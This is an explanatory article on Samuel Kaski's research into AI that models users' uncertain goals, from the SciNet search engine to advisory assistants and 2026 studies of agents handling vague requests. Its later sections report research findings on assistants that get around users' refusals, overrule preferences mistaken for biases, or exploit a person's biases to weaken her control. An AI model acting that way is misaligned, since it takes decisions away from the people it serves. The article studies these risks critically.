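# Samuel Kaski: the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and research on AI that helps people reach their goals

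## From a search engine to a national AI centre, up to 2019

Samuel Kaski is a Finnish computer scientist who works on probabilistic machine learning, which uses methods that represent uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive. As of December 2026, he is a professor at Aalto University in Finland and at the University of Manchester, where he leads the Manchester Centre for AI Fundamentals. He directs the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) and is founding director of ELLIS Institute Finland, a national machine learning institute launched in 2025. The Millennium Technology Prize's profile of him as a selection committee member, *Samuel Kaski*, lists 390 peer-reviewed papers, a Turing AI fellowship in Britain and an advanced grant from the European Research Council.

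Since the early 2010s, Kaski has worked on how computers can help people who cannot state exactly what they want. Most AI methods need a precise goal, which people often cannot give. A scientist new to a topic does not know which papers she is missing, and a doctor may never have written down her hunches about a drug. Kaski builds a probabilistic model of the person from their actions and uses it to offer choices, leaving the decision to the person.

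### Basic ideas

Suppose a student types "hand gestures" into a search engine. She may be after computer vision or after linguistics, and before she does anything else the program gives computer vision a probability of 0.2. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior. She then marks the keyword "recognition" as useful. If nine in ten computer vision readers would do that, and three in ten linguists, Bayes' rule gives

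$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

The new figure is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for whatever she does next.

The program's running estimate of what the user is looking for is called a user model. Fuller user models also include what she knows and what biases she has. Learning from her reactions as the program runs, rather than from a data set collected beforehand, is called human-in-the-loop learning. If the program also chooses which questions to ask her, it is doing active learning. For example, it might ask about a keyword that vision researchers and linguists would react to differently, because one that both would accept doesn't help it work out which field she is interested in.

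The last two terms apply to tasks with many steps. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for whoever pursues it. A Markov decision process has four parts: the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each next situation given the present one and the action taken, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the past affects what happens next only through the present situation. Once all four parts are known, an algorithm can in principle work out which action to take in each situation. Kaski studies cases where the person cannot write down the reward function, so the program has to infer it from their behaviour.

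### The search engine

In July 2021, FCAI wrote in *How modeling user intent could revolutionize what we can do with AI* that this line of research grew out of a search engine project of the early 2010s. The engine, SciNet, came from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology and helped scientists explore unfamiliar literature.

People who search for a document tend to use different words from the people who wrote it. *Interactive Intent Modeling*, an overview of the project by Ruotsalo, Jacucci and colleagues (2015), cites work from the 1980s in which two people favoured the same search term less than one time in five, which made 80 to 90 per cent of attempts fail in many common search situations. Earlier search engines tried to solve this by letting users mark whole documents as relevant or not. Few users did, because judging a document can take more effort than typing a new query.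 Those who did often narrowed the results so much after a few rounds that nothing new could appear.

SciNet let users rate single keywords, on the principle that people recognise a useful word more easily than they recall one. *Directing Exploratory Search*, which Głowacka, Ruotsalo and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2013, describes the mechanism. The user types a first query, and keywords appear inside a circle beside a list of articles. She drags a keyword towards the centre to raise its importance, or out of the circle to reject it. Scores range from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge or beyond. Rejected keywords do not reappear during the session. In the paper's example, a student who has typed "hand gestures" drags "recognition" to the centre and "language" and "communication" out of the circle. The next set of keywords includes technical terms such as "hidden Markov model".

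Behind the display is a linear model. Each keyword $i$ has a vector $k_i$ recording which documents contain it, weighted in favour of rare words. The model assumes that the user's expected score for the keyword is $k_i \cdot w$, where the unknown weights $w$ represent her interest. This $w$ is the user model. After each round the program fits an estimate $\hat w$ to all the scores so far by linear regression, and computes an estimated relevance $\hat r_i = k_i \cdot \hat w$ for every keyword. It then displays the keywords with the highest values of

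$$\hat r_i + \gamma \sigma_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the relevance estimate, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that sets how much uncertainty counts. If $\gamma$ were zero, the user would see only the keywords with the highest relevance estimates, and a poor first query could keep her from finding better ones. The second term means that a keyword from a region she has not yet judged can be shown despite a mediocre estimate, because her reaction to it would be informative. Głowacka and colleagues called this reinforcement learning. It is the simplest case, known as a bandit problem, in which the program balances what it can gain now against what it can learn but does not plan several steps ahead.

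The system then ranks the articles by the ten keywords with the highest weights and chooses which to show at random, favouring those that contain keywords the user liked. In simulations that replayed ten recorded searches, exploring both keywords and articles produced at least 20 per cent more new articles than exploring either alone. When the user types a new query, the system discards its user model and starts another, so that old interests do not affect the new search.

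Głowacka and colleagues tested the engine on 20 computer scientists (11 PhD researchers and 9 master's students). Each had 30 minutes to gather material for an essay on robotics or semantic search, both outside their speciality. Half used the new engine, and half used a conventional one that took typed queries. Both engines used the same retrieval method and the same database of more than 50 million documents. Experts who did not know which engine had produced an article then judged whether it was relevant, whether it was novel (uncommon, but showing a new side of the topic) and whether it was obvious. In the table below, precision is the share of displayed articles in each category, and recall is the share of all articles in that category that the user had been shown by the end.

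| | New engine | Typed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, relevant articles | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Recall, relevant articles | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Precision, novel articles | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Recall, novel articles | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Relevant articles found | 882 | 522 |
| Novel articles found | 570 | 228 |
| Obvious articles found | 253 | 223 |

Both engines found the well-known papers. They differed on the less well-known ones, which a person who lacks the right words should need the most help to find. The conventional engine was slightly ahead for the first few minutes, probably because an easy first query quickly brings in the obvious papers.

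Recall in this study counts articles that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read them. Users of the new engine went through 14.7 rounds on average, against 8 with the conventional one, so part of the gain comes from showing more results per half hour. Precision barely fell as the volume grew, though, so many of the extra articles were relevant. The conventional engine lacked the user model, the circle of keywords and the random draw, so comparing the two engines cannot show how much each component contributed. Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Intent Modeling for Exploratory Search*, likewise credited the combination of modelling and visual display. The 2015 overview adds that experts gave higher grades to what users of SciNet produced, which partly addresses the concern about unread articles. It also reports an improvement of over 100 per cent in task-level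 performance, but in the 2013 experiment only the combined score for novel articles doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18, while the one for relevant articles rose by two thirds.

The conference gave Głowacka and colleagues a best paper award. By February 2015, a company called Etsimo had formed to commercialise the engine, according to the University of Helsinki's *New search engine lets users look for relevant results faster* (2015).

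Ten people tried the engine before the main experiment and rated its usability at 79.5 out of 100, but some complained that the keywords changed too fast and asked for a back button. Kaski, Glowacka and Kangasrääsiö (2015), in *Improving Controllability and Predictability of Interactive Recommendation Interfaces for Exploratory Search*, attributed part of such problems to the user model, which usually represents the user as a passive source of relevance scores. Because users try to steer the search and their needs change as they learn, the engine's response can seem at odds with what they just did.

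### Asking medical experts

The same idea was soon applied in medicine, where the person in the loop was an expert with knowledge missing from the data. Iiris Sundin, a doctoral student of Kaski's, took it up after reading his work on user modelling. In FCAI's *When physician and AI work together, the patient benefits* (2019), she explained that physicians have a great deal of unwritten knowledge that can't be fed directly into a learning algorithm. This knowledge is also uncertain, and a model that uses it has to account for that.

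In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tried to predict how strongly a patient's cancer cells would respond to a given drug. They had bone marrow samples from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each sample, they had 3,032 genomic features, nearly all of them mutations, and laboratory responses to 12 drugs. With about sixty times as many features as patients, an algorithm can easily find patterns that are due to chance.

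Their model assumes that most features do not matter. For each drug, a feature's weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve around zero, and the posterior gives the probability of each case. The model treats the expert's answers as additional, fallible data. If a feature matters for a drug, the expert calls it relevant with probability $\pi$; if it does not, she calls it relevant with probability $1-\pi$. Answers about whether a feature makes the cells more or less sensitive are modelled in the same way. The researchers set the prior for $\pi$ as if experts were right nine times in ten, and the model could revise that figure.

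Two myeloma specialists (a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate) filled in a form on 161 mutations known to be linked to cancer and 7 larger chromosome changes. For each of the 2,016 pairs of these features with 12 drugs, they marked whether the feature was relevant and in which direction, or that they did not know. They were told not to consult databases, because the aim was to collect what they already knew.

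Predicting the average response for every patient gives a mean squared error of 1.06 on the study's scale. The genomic data alone lowered the error to 0.93, and adding the senior researcher's answers on one form lowered it by another 8 per cent, to 0.86. The second drop was about half the size of the first. The senior researcher's answers also raised the chance of ranking two patients in the right order from 0.61 to 0.65, where a coin toss would give 0.50. The doctoral candidate's answers helped much less, lowering the error only to 0.92.

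To spare experts from filling in all 2,016 boxes, Sundin and colleagues also tested two ways of choosing the questions. One calculates, for every unanswered pair, how far the expert's likely answer would move the predictions, and asks about the pair with the largest expected shift. The other, taken from the search engine, estimates which questions the expert will be able to answer and adds a bonus for uncertainty. To reach half of the possible improvement, the first method needed on average 23 per cent as many questions as random choice did, and the second 32 per cent. The first method took 496 questions with the senior researcher's answers and only 43 with the doctoral candidate's, though the doctoral candidate's answers could hardly improve the predictions. The second method did not clearly beat random choice on the doctoral candidate's answers.

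The 2017 experiment used only two experts, and both had seen the data before, although the authors asked them to answer from general knowledge. FCAI later described the technology as a dialogue between an application and doctors, but in the experiment the experts filled in their form once and a computer replayed the answers in different orders. The published version, *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge* (Sundin, Peltola and colleagues, June 2018), added a second application, the prediction of metabolic traits, and reported that well-chosen questions cut the expert's workload to about 11 per cent of a baseline. The cancer work still measured the response of cells in a laboratory. It did not test whether patients fare better when a doctor works with such a model, so the title of FCAI's 2019 article goes further than this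 evidence.

### The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence

By then Kaski was running FCAI, which Aalto University and the University of Helsinki started in 2017. The applied research organisation VTT joined them, and Aalto University's *Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence FCAI and VTT join forces* cited VTT's industry networks and experience with applied technology as the reasons. The Academy of Finland (now the Research Council of Finland) made FCAI one of its Flagships, large research centres that it funds for a fixed term. In a launch notice to the Bayesian statistics community, Kaski put the centre's total budget from all funders at €250 million over eight years, without giving the Academy's share.

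The Research Council of Finland's *FCAI* names three key issues for the centre's research: data efficiency, understandability, and trust and ethics. Data efficiency means learning from small data sets, which matters in cases like that of the 51 myeloma patients. Understandability is about whether people can follow what an AI system does, and trust and ethics are about when they can reasonably rely on it. By 2019 the centre had research programmes on interactive AI, privacy and security, data-efficient deep learning, easier-to-use probabilistic methods, and inference with simulators. Kaski has since said that his search engine project gave FCAI much more than one of these programmes. In the 2021 article, FCAI credited that project as the origin of its joint methodological goal, which is to develop AI that assists people in decisions, design and modelling.

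As director, Kaski recruited for the centre, and his launch notice invited postdoctoral researchers, professors on sabbatical and software developers to Helsinki. He also spoke for the centre in public and argued its case to the government. His work with the government had begun by May 2017, when he joined the steering group preparing a proposal for Finland's national AI programme (Ahlgren, 2017, *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland’s AI future*). In 2019 the economics ministry published the programme's final report, which listed FCAI's founding and its Flagship funding among the main steps Finland had already taken. Because Kaski had helped prepare the programme, the report is not an independent assessment of the centre.

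Finland took over the presidency of the Council of the European Union in July 2019 and put digital development and AI on its agenda. Kaski welcomed this but told FCAI that the EU needed "new big things" beyond the supercomputers it had just agreed to build, one of them in Finland. He also said Finland should not let its own AI programme slow down while it worked for the whole Union. He pointed out that China and the United States were putting large sums into AI research, and said Europe would lose its researchers to them if it reacted too late. He thought Europe could respond, since its leading AI researchers were organising into networks and the EU was working on an investment plan. FCAI advised the new Finnish government to build on the country's strength in small-data research and in business-to-business companies, reform research funding, and encourage firms to invest in AI.

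According to FCAI's *Politics*, Kaski joined the Research and Innovation Council in October 2019. The council advises the government on research and innovation policy, and Prime Minister Antti Rinne chaired it at the time. Antti Vasara, the chief executive of VTT, joined at the same time as Kaski, so two of the seven members from outside the government came from FCAI's host organisations.

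## Modelling a user who is trying to teach the machine, 2019 to 2021

In 2015 Kaski and two colleagues traced some of the search engine's faults to a user model that treated people as passive sources of scores. His group then tried to model how people actually behave. In an example adapted from FCAI's *Designing AI that understands humans’ goals better* (2019), someone wants a word-search program to arrive at "football", but so far it has offered her only foods. When it offers its first sport, say tennis, she will probably call the word useful, because a "yes" moves the search towards sport. A program that takes her "yes" literally will conclude that she is interested in tennis.

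Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, measured how much people steer in this way. They showed 21 participants a curve, and a program that could not see it tried to find its highest point. The program picked a position, and the participant entered a height for it, true or not. On a scale from 0 for a truthful answer to 100 for the largest distortion the screen allowed, the answers averaged 19.7. The program found high points faster with these answers than with truthful ones, and 19 of the 21 participants beat the truthful baseline on average. However, the task made steering easy because participants could see the whole curve and the program's current estimate of it. In a small pilot without that display, people steered much less well.

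To anticipate such behaviour, a program needs something like what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants, believes and intends. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorted user models by how much planning they attribute to the user. In the simplest, the designer fixes the user's behaviour in advance. Most recommender systems learn a profile of her interests, but they treat each answer as a reaction to the item in front of her. The Helsinki search engine did the same. Other models assume that she plans, but only as if the system never changed. The most demanding models assume that she realises the system learns from her and that she chooses her answers accordingly, so the program's model of her has to include a model of the program.

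### How the model works

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built a user model with this nested structure in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*. Kaski was one of the paper's four authors. They presented the work in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Their program has a list of words, each described by a vector of features $x_k$. The user's goal is a vector of weights $\theta^*$, which she knows and the program does not. The probability that word $k$ is relevant to her is

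$$\mu_k = \sigma(x_k^{\top}\theta^*)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A passive user says "yes" with exactly this probability. The program keeps a posterior over possible goals. To choose a question, it draws one goal at random from the posterior and asks about the word that would be most relevant if that goal were the true one. It therefore asks mostly about promising words but sometimes tries others.

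A user who plans her answers faces a Markov decision process. The situation is the history $h_t$ of questions and answers up to the current question, and her possible actions are "yes" and "no". What follows depends on the program, which updates its posterior and picks another word. Her reward is $x_t^{\top}\theta^*$, which is higher the more relevant that word is. Let $Q^*(h_t, y; \theta^*)$ be the total reward she can expect if she answers $y$ now and chooses her later answers as well as possible. Because people plan imperfectly, the model gives her answer $y_t$ the probability

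$$p(y_t \mid h_t, \theta^*) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(h_t, y_t; \theta^*)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(h_t, y'; \theta^*)\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how well she plans. When $\beta$ is zero, she answers at random, and when it is very large, she nearly always gives the best answer.

The program then infers the user's goal from her answer, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. For each possible goal, it computes how likely a planning user with that goal would be to give this answer, and it uses Bayes' rule to update the posterior.

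Most of the experiments assume that the user looks only one question ahead, since Peltola and colleagues did not expect people to predict the program for long. The formula then leaves out the relevance of the current word, and the user compares the words likely to follow a "yes" with those likely to follow a "no". In one example, ten options lie in a row, with a peak of relevance towards each end, and the program first asks about option six, whose relevance is only 0.06. A passive user would almost certainly say "no", but the planning user says "yes" because that makes the next question more likely to be about an option near the higher peak.

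Answers from such a user can also carry more information. To find the better of two unrelated words, a program that assumes a passive user has to ask about both several times. A program that correctly assumes the user is a perfect planner needs only one answer, because she says "yes" to the better word and "no" to the worse.

### When the user is not teaching

This way of reading answers can go wrong if the user is simply answering the question. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from the paper, take two equally likely goals, A and B. A passive user says "yes" to a certain item with probability 0.6 if her goal is A and 0.4 if it is B. One "yes" raises the probability of A from 0.5 to

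$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.60$$

Now let the program assume that she exaggerates in order to teach. A simple stand-in for the planning calculation is to cube both probabilities and renormalise, which gives

$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.4^3} = \frac{0.216}{0.280} \approx 0.77$$

If she really does exaggerate this much, 0.77 is correct. If she was not teaching, it is overconfident. In 1,000 sessions with passive users, half with each goal, 300 users with goal A and 200 with goal B would say "yes". A would be the goal in 60 per cent of those sessions, and the program would put it at 77 per cent. Further "yes" answers to similar items widen the gap at first:

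| "Yes" answers | Probability of A, passive user assumed | Probability of A, teaching user assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The opposite mistake is to take a teaching user literally. The program is then at 0.60 when it could be at 0.77, so it is too cautious and has to ask more questions.

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the program share a goal. A program that reads people literally is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a program that expects teaching would. The literal program also does at least as well with a person who teaches as it does with a literal person. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher.

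They also tested the idea on data from 60 people who had shown how to get through a grid game, some of them with a bonus for teaching a learner. The literal reading did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach in different ways. The literal model fitted 30 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did.

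Peltola and colleagues guarded against the problem by mixing the two readings:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{passive}}(y_t) + \alpha\,p_{\text{teaching}}(y_t)$$

The program starts by treating every value of the weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates its estimate after each answer. In the illustration, the first "yes" would then raise A to 0.69. Milli and Dragan had tried a similar mixture on their grid data and found no improvement, so it was unclear whether this one would work with real people.

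### Simulations and a study with ten people

In each of 100 simulations, Peltola and colleagues drew 100 words from a set of 10,000, made one the target and let the program ask 30 questions. A planning user improved the results even when the program took her answers literally, and improved them further when the program modelled her planning. Performance dropped markedly when the program modelled a passive user as a teacher. The mixture did about as well as the correct model with either kind of user, but the test favours it because each simulated user behaved exactly like one of its two components.

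Planning three or four questions ahead helped more, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 words and four steps, each answer can lead to 100 million sequences of questions. The paper cut this to eight by replacing the possible next words with a weighted average of them.

The user study had ten participants, all university students or researchers, and used a list of only 20 words. Each participant received a target word and was asked to help the program find it as fast as possible by answering "yes" or "no" to 15 questions about whether a word was relevant. Every participant went through all 20 targets with two versions of the program, one that assumed a passive user and one with the mixture. Participants did not know which version they were using, and both versions began with the same question. Participants earned an extra cinema ticket if the result was fast enough. The words the program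 asked about were more relevant in total with the mixture, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions.

So the mixture helped real people, but on a very small problem. A program that went through the list in random order would reach the target within 15 questions three times out of four. The instructions also told participants to help the program, which encourages teaching. The study did not test a version that always expected a teacher, so it cannot show whether people need the mixture as a safeguard. Above all, the participants knew their target exactly. According to the paper, a person might not in more realistic uses, which would need better cognitive models of the user.

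### The Interactive AI programme

FCAI had started a research programme on such questions, called Interactive AI, in 2018. Antti Oulasvirta, who works on user interfaces at Aalto, coordinated it. The programme's web page, FCAI's *Interactive AI* (2020), lists the groups of 13 professors, including Kaski's. It describes the goal as AI that understands people's goals and abilities better, aligns its objectives with theirs and takes initiative more sensitively. To be trustworthy, the AI should not diminish people's "autonomy and competence". FCAI wanted to strengthen both, and contrasted this with automating people's tasks or replacing them.

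The researchers also wanted systems to adapt to a single person from a few observations. This is hard because, as FCAI put it, a person's reward function is hidden, changes over time and is practically impossible to learn from observation alone. They therefore planned to build in knowledge about people from the start, using cognitive models in which a person does as well as their limits allow. They also wanted a system to predict how each of its actions would affect the person. The machine-teaching and steering experiments covered only part of this agenda. They measured how well a program pursued a fixed goal, not whether people felt more capable or more in control.

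In December 2019 Kaski told FCAI that AI systems could understand users' goals "only in very simple situations" and that truly helpful assistants needed a lot more work. In July 2021 he told FCAI that AI could not help users who were unable to formulate clearly what they wanted, so the range of problems it could help with was "extremely limited". FCAI proposed a system that would offer people alternatives and show them the outcome of each, so that they could work out their goals as they went. Kaski made both statements before general-purpose language model assistants came into wide use.

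### What language model assistants have changed

These assistants accept a vague request in ordinary language without needing a list of possible goals first. They can also build user models far broader than anything in the 2019 experiments. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) had a language model observe what people do on their computers and write statements about those people, each with a confidence score. For instance, it might infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. It revises the statements as new observations arrive. When 18 people judged statements that the system had drawn from their email, they rated 76 per cent as accurate on average, including all of those with the highest confidence. The scores serve the same purpose as Kaski's probabilities, but the language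 model generates them directly instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule.

Kaski's 2021 statement is therefore no longer true as it stands, but assistants still often guess at a missing goal when they should ask. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports with citations. They collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question or the right technical term. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, three agents wrote reports that met the original need less well, although the citations were as sound as before. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing the gap, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

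Agents that carry out tasks on a computer have similar trouble. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 48 such tasks over 20,160 runs. Ambiguous or missing goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Part of that drop came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask for clarification, which the test never provided.

Language models can also become less accurate when a user's goals change during a conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned standard test questions into conversations in which a simulated user reveals details gradually, corrects some of them and switches tasks. After six such changes, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent, and the other eight models also did worse on these problems. The loss was smaller on some other tasks, such as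 software engineering, where GPT 5.5 fell from 86 to 80 per cent.

Other researchers have since taken up FCAI's idea of helping people form their goals. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a way to train language models to do this. The method raised satisfaction in three domains and also worked with real users. Even experts with hard technical problems seem to need such help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for solutions by repeatedly rewriting programs. They discovered and refined their goals partly by seeing what the system produced.

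## Manchester, the Turing AI fellowship and assistants that advise, 2021 to 2024

In July 2021 Kaski won a Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship, a large grant to develop AI that helps people work out their goals. He was one of the first five holders of the fellowship, which comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder. The University of Manchester, where he was already professor of AI, announced the award in *New Human-AI Research Teams could be the future of research* (2021). FCAI reported that he would remain at Aalto part-time, continue to direct FCAI and serve as research director of Manchester's Christabel Pankhurst Institute, which develops health technology.

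The fellowship pays for a research group for five years. According to FCAI, a little over €5 million comes from UKRI and more than another €10 million from the university and its partners. The university announced the award on 30 July 2021, but the British government's list of fellows, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* (2025), dates it to October. Five years from either date had passed by December 2026, but none of the announcements gives an end date, so the grant may have run longer.

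The project, "Human-AI Research Teams", addresses the need to specify a goal in detail before AI can help. Kaski's example was drug design, where programs can generate candidate molecules once someone has written down exactly what makes a molecule good. He told the university that if that description is imperfect, the system will "very cleverly produce results we do not want". In *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, UKRI credits him with establishing the Manchester Centre for AI Fundamentals and a Manchester unit of ELLIS, the European machine learning network.

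FCAI's second Flagship term was confirmed in 2022. Four of the papers described below acknowledge both FCAI's Flagship funding and the British fellowship.

### Advice instead of automation

Most design software requires users to specify a goal before it searches for a solution. In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) illustrated the problem with this using the example of a tourist planning a day in a foreign city. She can't say how many museums are too many until she has seen what else there is and tried a few combinations. A program could have her compare pairs of finished plans, but learning a complex goal this way can take hundreds of questions. It could instead infer her goal from how she plans a trip, but people are limited in what they can demonstrate. If the program then plans the trip alone, any mistake about her goal will affect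 the plan.

Some earlier assistants learned the person's goal while working alongside them, but these assistants acted on their own, so the person had to watch them closely. De Peuter and colleagues wanted the assistant to recommend one change at a time and show its consequences, such as the extra cost and walking distance. The tourist accepts the change or does something else, and the assistant learns from her choice.

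De Peuter and Kaski (2022) turned this into a general method in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has never seen this user solve this problem before. The method treats the user's problem as a Markov decision process. In the day-trip problem, the situation $s$ is her current list of places, and each action $a$ adds or removes one. The assistant knows how actions change the situation but not her reward function, which depends on unknown parameters $\omega$ such as her interests and budget. It also doesn't know her biases, which are described by a second set of parameters, $\theta$.

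A user model, $\hat\pi(a \mid s, a'; \theta, \omega)$, gives the probability that a user with these parameters takes action $a$ after the assistant has recommended $a'$. The assistant then has a decision problem of its own. Its actions are pieces of advice, and its reward is whatever she gains. Advice can change the situation only through what she decides to do:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\omega,\theta}(s' \mid s, a') = \sum_{a} \hat\pi(a \mid s, a'; \theta, \omega)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

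Here $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that her action $a$ leads to the situation $s'$.

In the experiments, the simulated user first picks an action $a$ herself, with better actions being more likely. She then switches to the recommendation with probability

$$p(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta_2\left[\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a)\right]\right)}$$

where $\hat Q$ is how good each action looks to her, which may differ from how good it is. With $\beta_2 = 20$, a typical value in the day-trip simulations, she accepts 88 per cent of recommendations that look better than her own choice by 0.1, and 12 per cent of those that look worse by 0.1.

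The assistant has to infer biases and goals together because a refusal can come from either. Suppose it recommends a distant art museum and the user says no. She may dislike art, or she may refuse to consider anything far from her current route. To put invented numbers on this, let half of all users like art and let half of each group have the distance bias. Users who like art accept an art museum nine times in ten, unless it is far away and they have the bias, in which case they accept one time in ten. Users who dislike art always accept one time in ten. The user refuses the distant museum and then accepts a nearby gallery:

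| | Probability that she likes art, bias ignored | Probability that she likes art, bias modelled |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After she refuses the distant museum | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| After she accepts the nearby gallery | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The assistant that ignores the bias has made no overall progress, while the other has learned that she probably likes art and that it should recommend places nearby.

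To choose its advice, the assistant runs hundreds of thousands of short simulations. Each draws one possible user from the posterior and plays out how she would react. The assistant may choose a piece of advice partly for what her reaction would reveal, as the search engine does with keywords.

### What automation adds

De Peuter and Kaski simulated 75 users, each planning a 12-hour day from 100 places of interest. About half had a distance bias like the one above and would not consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their route. The advising assistant was compared with three methods that automated the planning. One watched the user for a while and then took over, another first asked the user to compare pairs of trips, and the third acted by default but handed individual decisions back to the user when it was unsure. The advising assistant produced significantly better trips than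 all three from 18 user interactions onward, and a version that could also change the trip directly did significantly better than them from 8. After 11 interactions, assistants that assumed every user had the bias, or that none did, fell behind the one that inferred whether each user had it.

Automation helped partly by getting around the user's refusals. In a further 50 runs with unbiased users, letting the assistant change the trip directly brought no significant advantage. With biased users, it could add good places that they would have refused to consider. This helps if the refusal comes from a bias, but if the assistant has mistaken a real preference for a bias, it overrules the user, who can't interrupt it. De Peuter and Kaski wrote that the version combining advice with automation loses some of the safety guarantees of advice alone.

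Their second experiment shows that automation does not always raise the reward. Simulated managers decided how much of each of three products to make over 50 periods, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. The table gives the average reward over 20 runs.

| Help given to the manager | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation that sometimes hands a decision back | 163.1 |
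| Automation after watching the manager | 165.6 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice alone came close to the best possible result, but the manager had to make all 50 decisions. After 19 interactions, the combined version earned more for the same amount of the manager's work. Automation saved effort here but lowered the total reward somewhat.

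### A machine that the user can override

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, let the machine act unless the user objected. ("Centaur" is their word for a decision-maker that is half human and half AI.) The machine announces an action, and the user either lets it happen or replaces it, which costs some effort $c$. In the simulations, the user expects the machine to behave as they would from the next step on. They therefore override exactly when

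$$V - Q(a_m) > c$$

where $V$ is the value they see in their own best action and $Q(a_m)$ the value they see in the machine's. Unlike the advising assistant, the machine knows the goal from the start. It has to infer the user's biases and the cost $c$.

In one simulation, someone who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and they give in when they get close. Çelikok and colleagues modelled this by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+\gamma t)$, with $\gamma = 7.5$. If a doughnut is worth 5 and the vegan meal 10, their discounted values are 0.59 and 0.43 when the doughnut is one step away and the restaurant three, so the person chooses the doughnut. Ten steps earlier, the values were 0.06 and 0.10, so the person preferred the restaurant.

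At a very low overriding cost of 0.01, the user always overrode the car and ended up at the doughnut shop. At a cost of 0.21, the car learned from being overridden and took a detour that avoided the shop. The detour was two steps longer, but the user accepted it because overriding wasn't worth the effort. Above about 0.4, the car could drive straight past the shop. The user can always override the car, but the car's influence on the route depends on how much effort that takes. Çelikok and colleagues noted that a very high cost can also represent a person who relies on the machine too much.

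Overrides can also correct the machine. In another simulation, only the user understood the task at first, and the machine learned to do about as well as the user by avoiding actions that led the user to override it.

An AI assistant has more difficulty helping a user when the two disagree about the facts. Çelikok and colleagues described a rover that has to collect good rocks and can test them from a distance. The assistant's model correctly treats the sensor as accurate, but the user thinks it is poor and won't let the rover pick up a rock based on a distant reading. The assistant could repeat the measurement until the user is convinced, but this may take longer than driving to every rock. In such cases the assistant may be unable to help, even though it and the user have the same goal.

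### When the user model is wrong

All these methods depend on the user model. If it is wrong, the assistant misreads refusals and gives advice that doesn't suit the user. More data may not fix this. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observers cannot always infer both a person's goals and their biases from behaviour alone. A tourist who never visits distant museums may dislike them or may never consider them. If both explanations predict the same choices in every situation, observing more of her choices won't show which is right. The assistant's designers therefore have to assume something about people's biases.

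De Peuter and Kaski answer that bad advice does little harm because the user can ignore it. Their results partly support this. The advising assistant estimated the reward function only slightly better than its rivals did, too little to explain its lead, and De Peuter and Kaski attributed more of the lead to users rejecting bad advice. However, this protection works only if people recognise bad advice, and some biases could make them follow it. They suggested including those biases in the user model, but then the protection again depends on the model being right. They also warned that an assistant with a very accurate user model could exploit a person's biases to weaken her control.

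Çelikok and colleagues answered that all models of humans are wrong but some are useful, and that the machine needs only a useful one. Neither paper tested how wrong a model can be before it stops being useful. The simulated users behaved according to the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. In the day-trip experiment, the assistant wrongly assumed that all users were equally good at choosing for themselves, but this one small mismatch did not make its help any worse.

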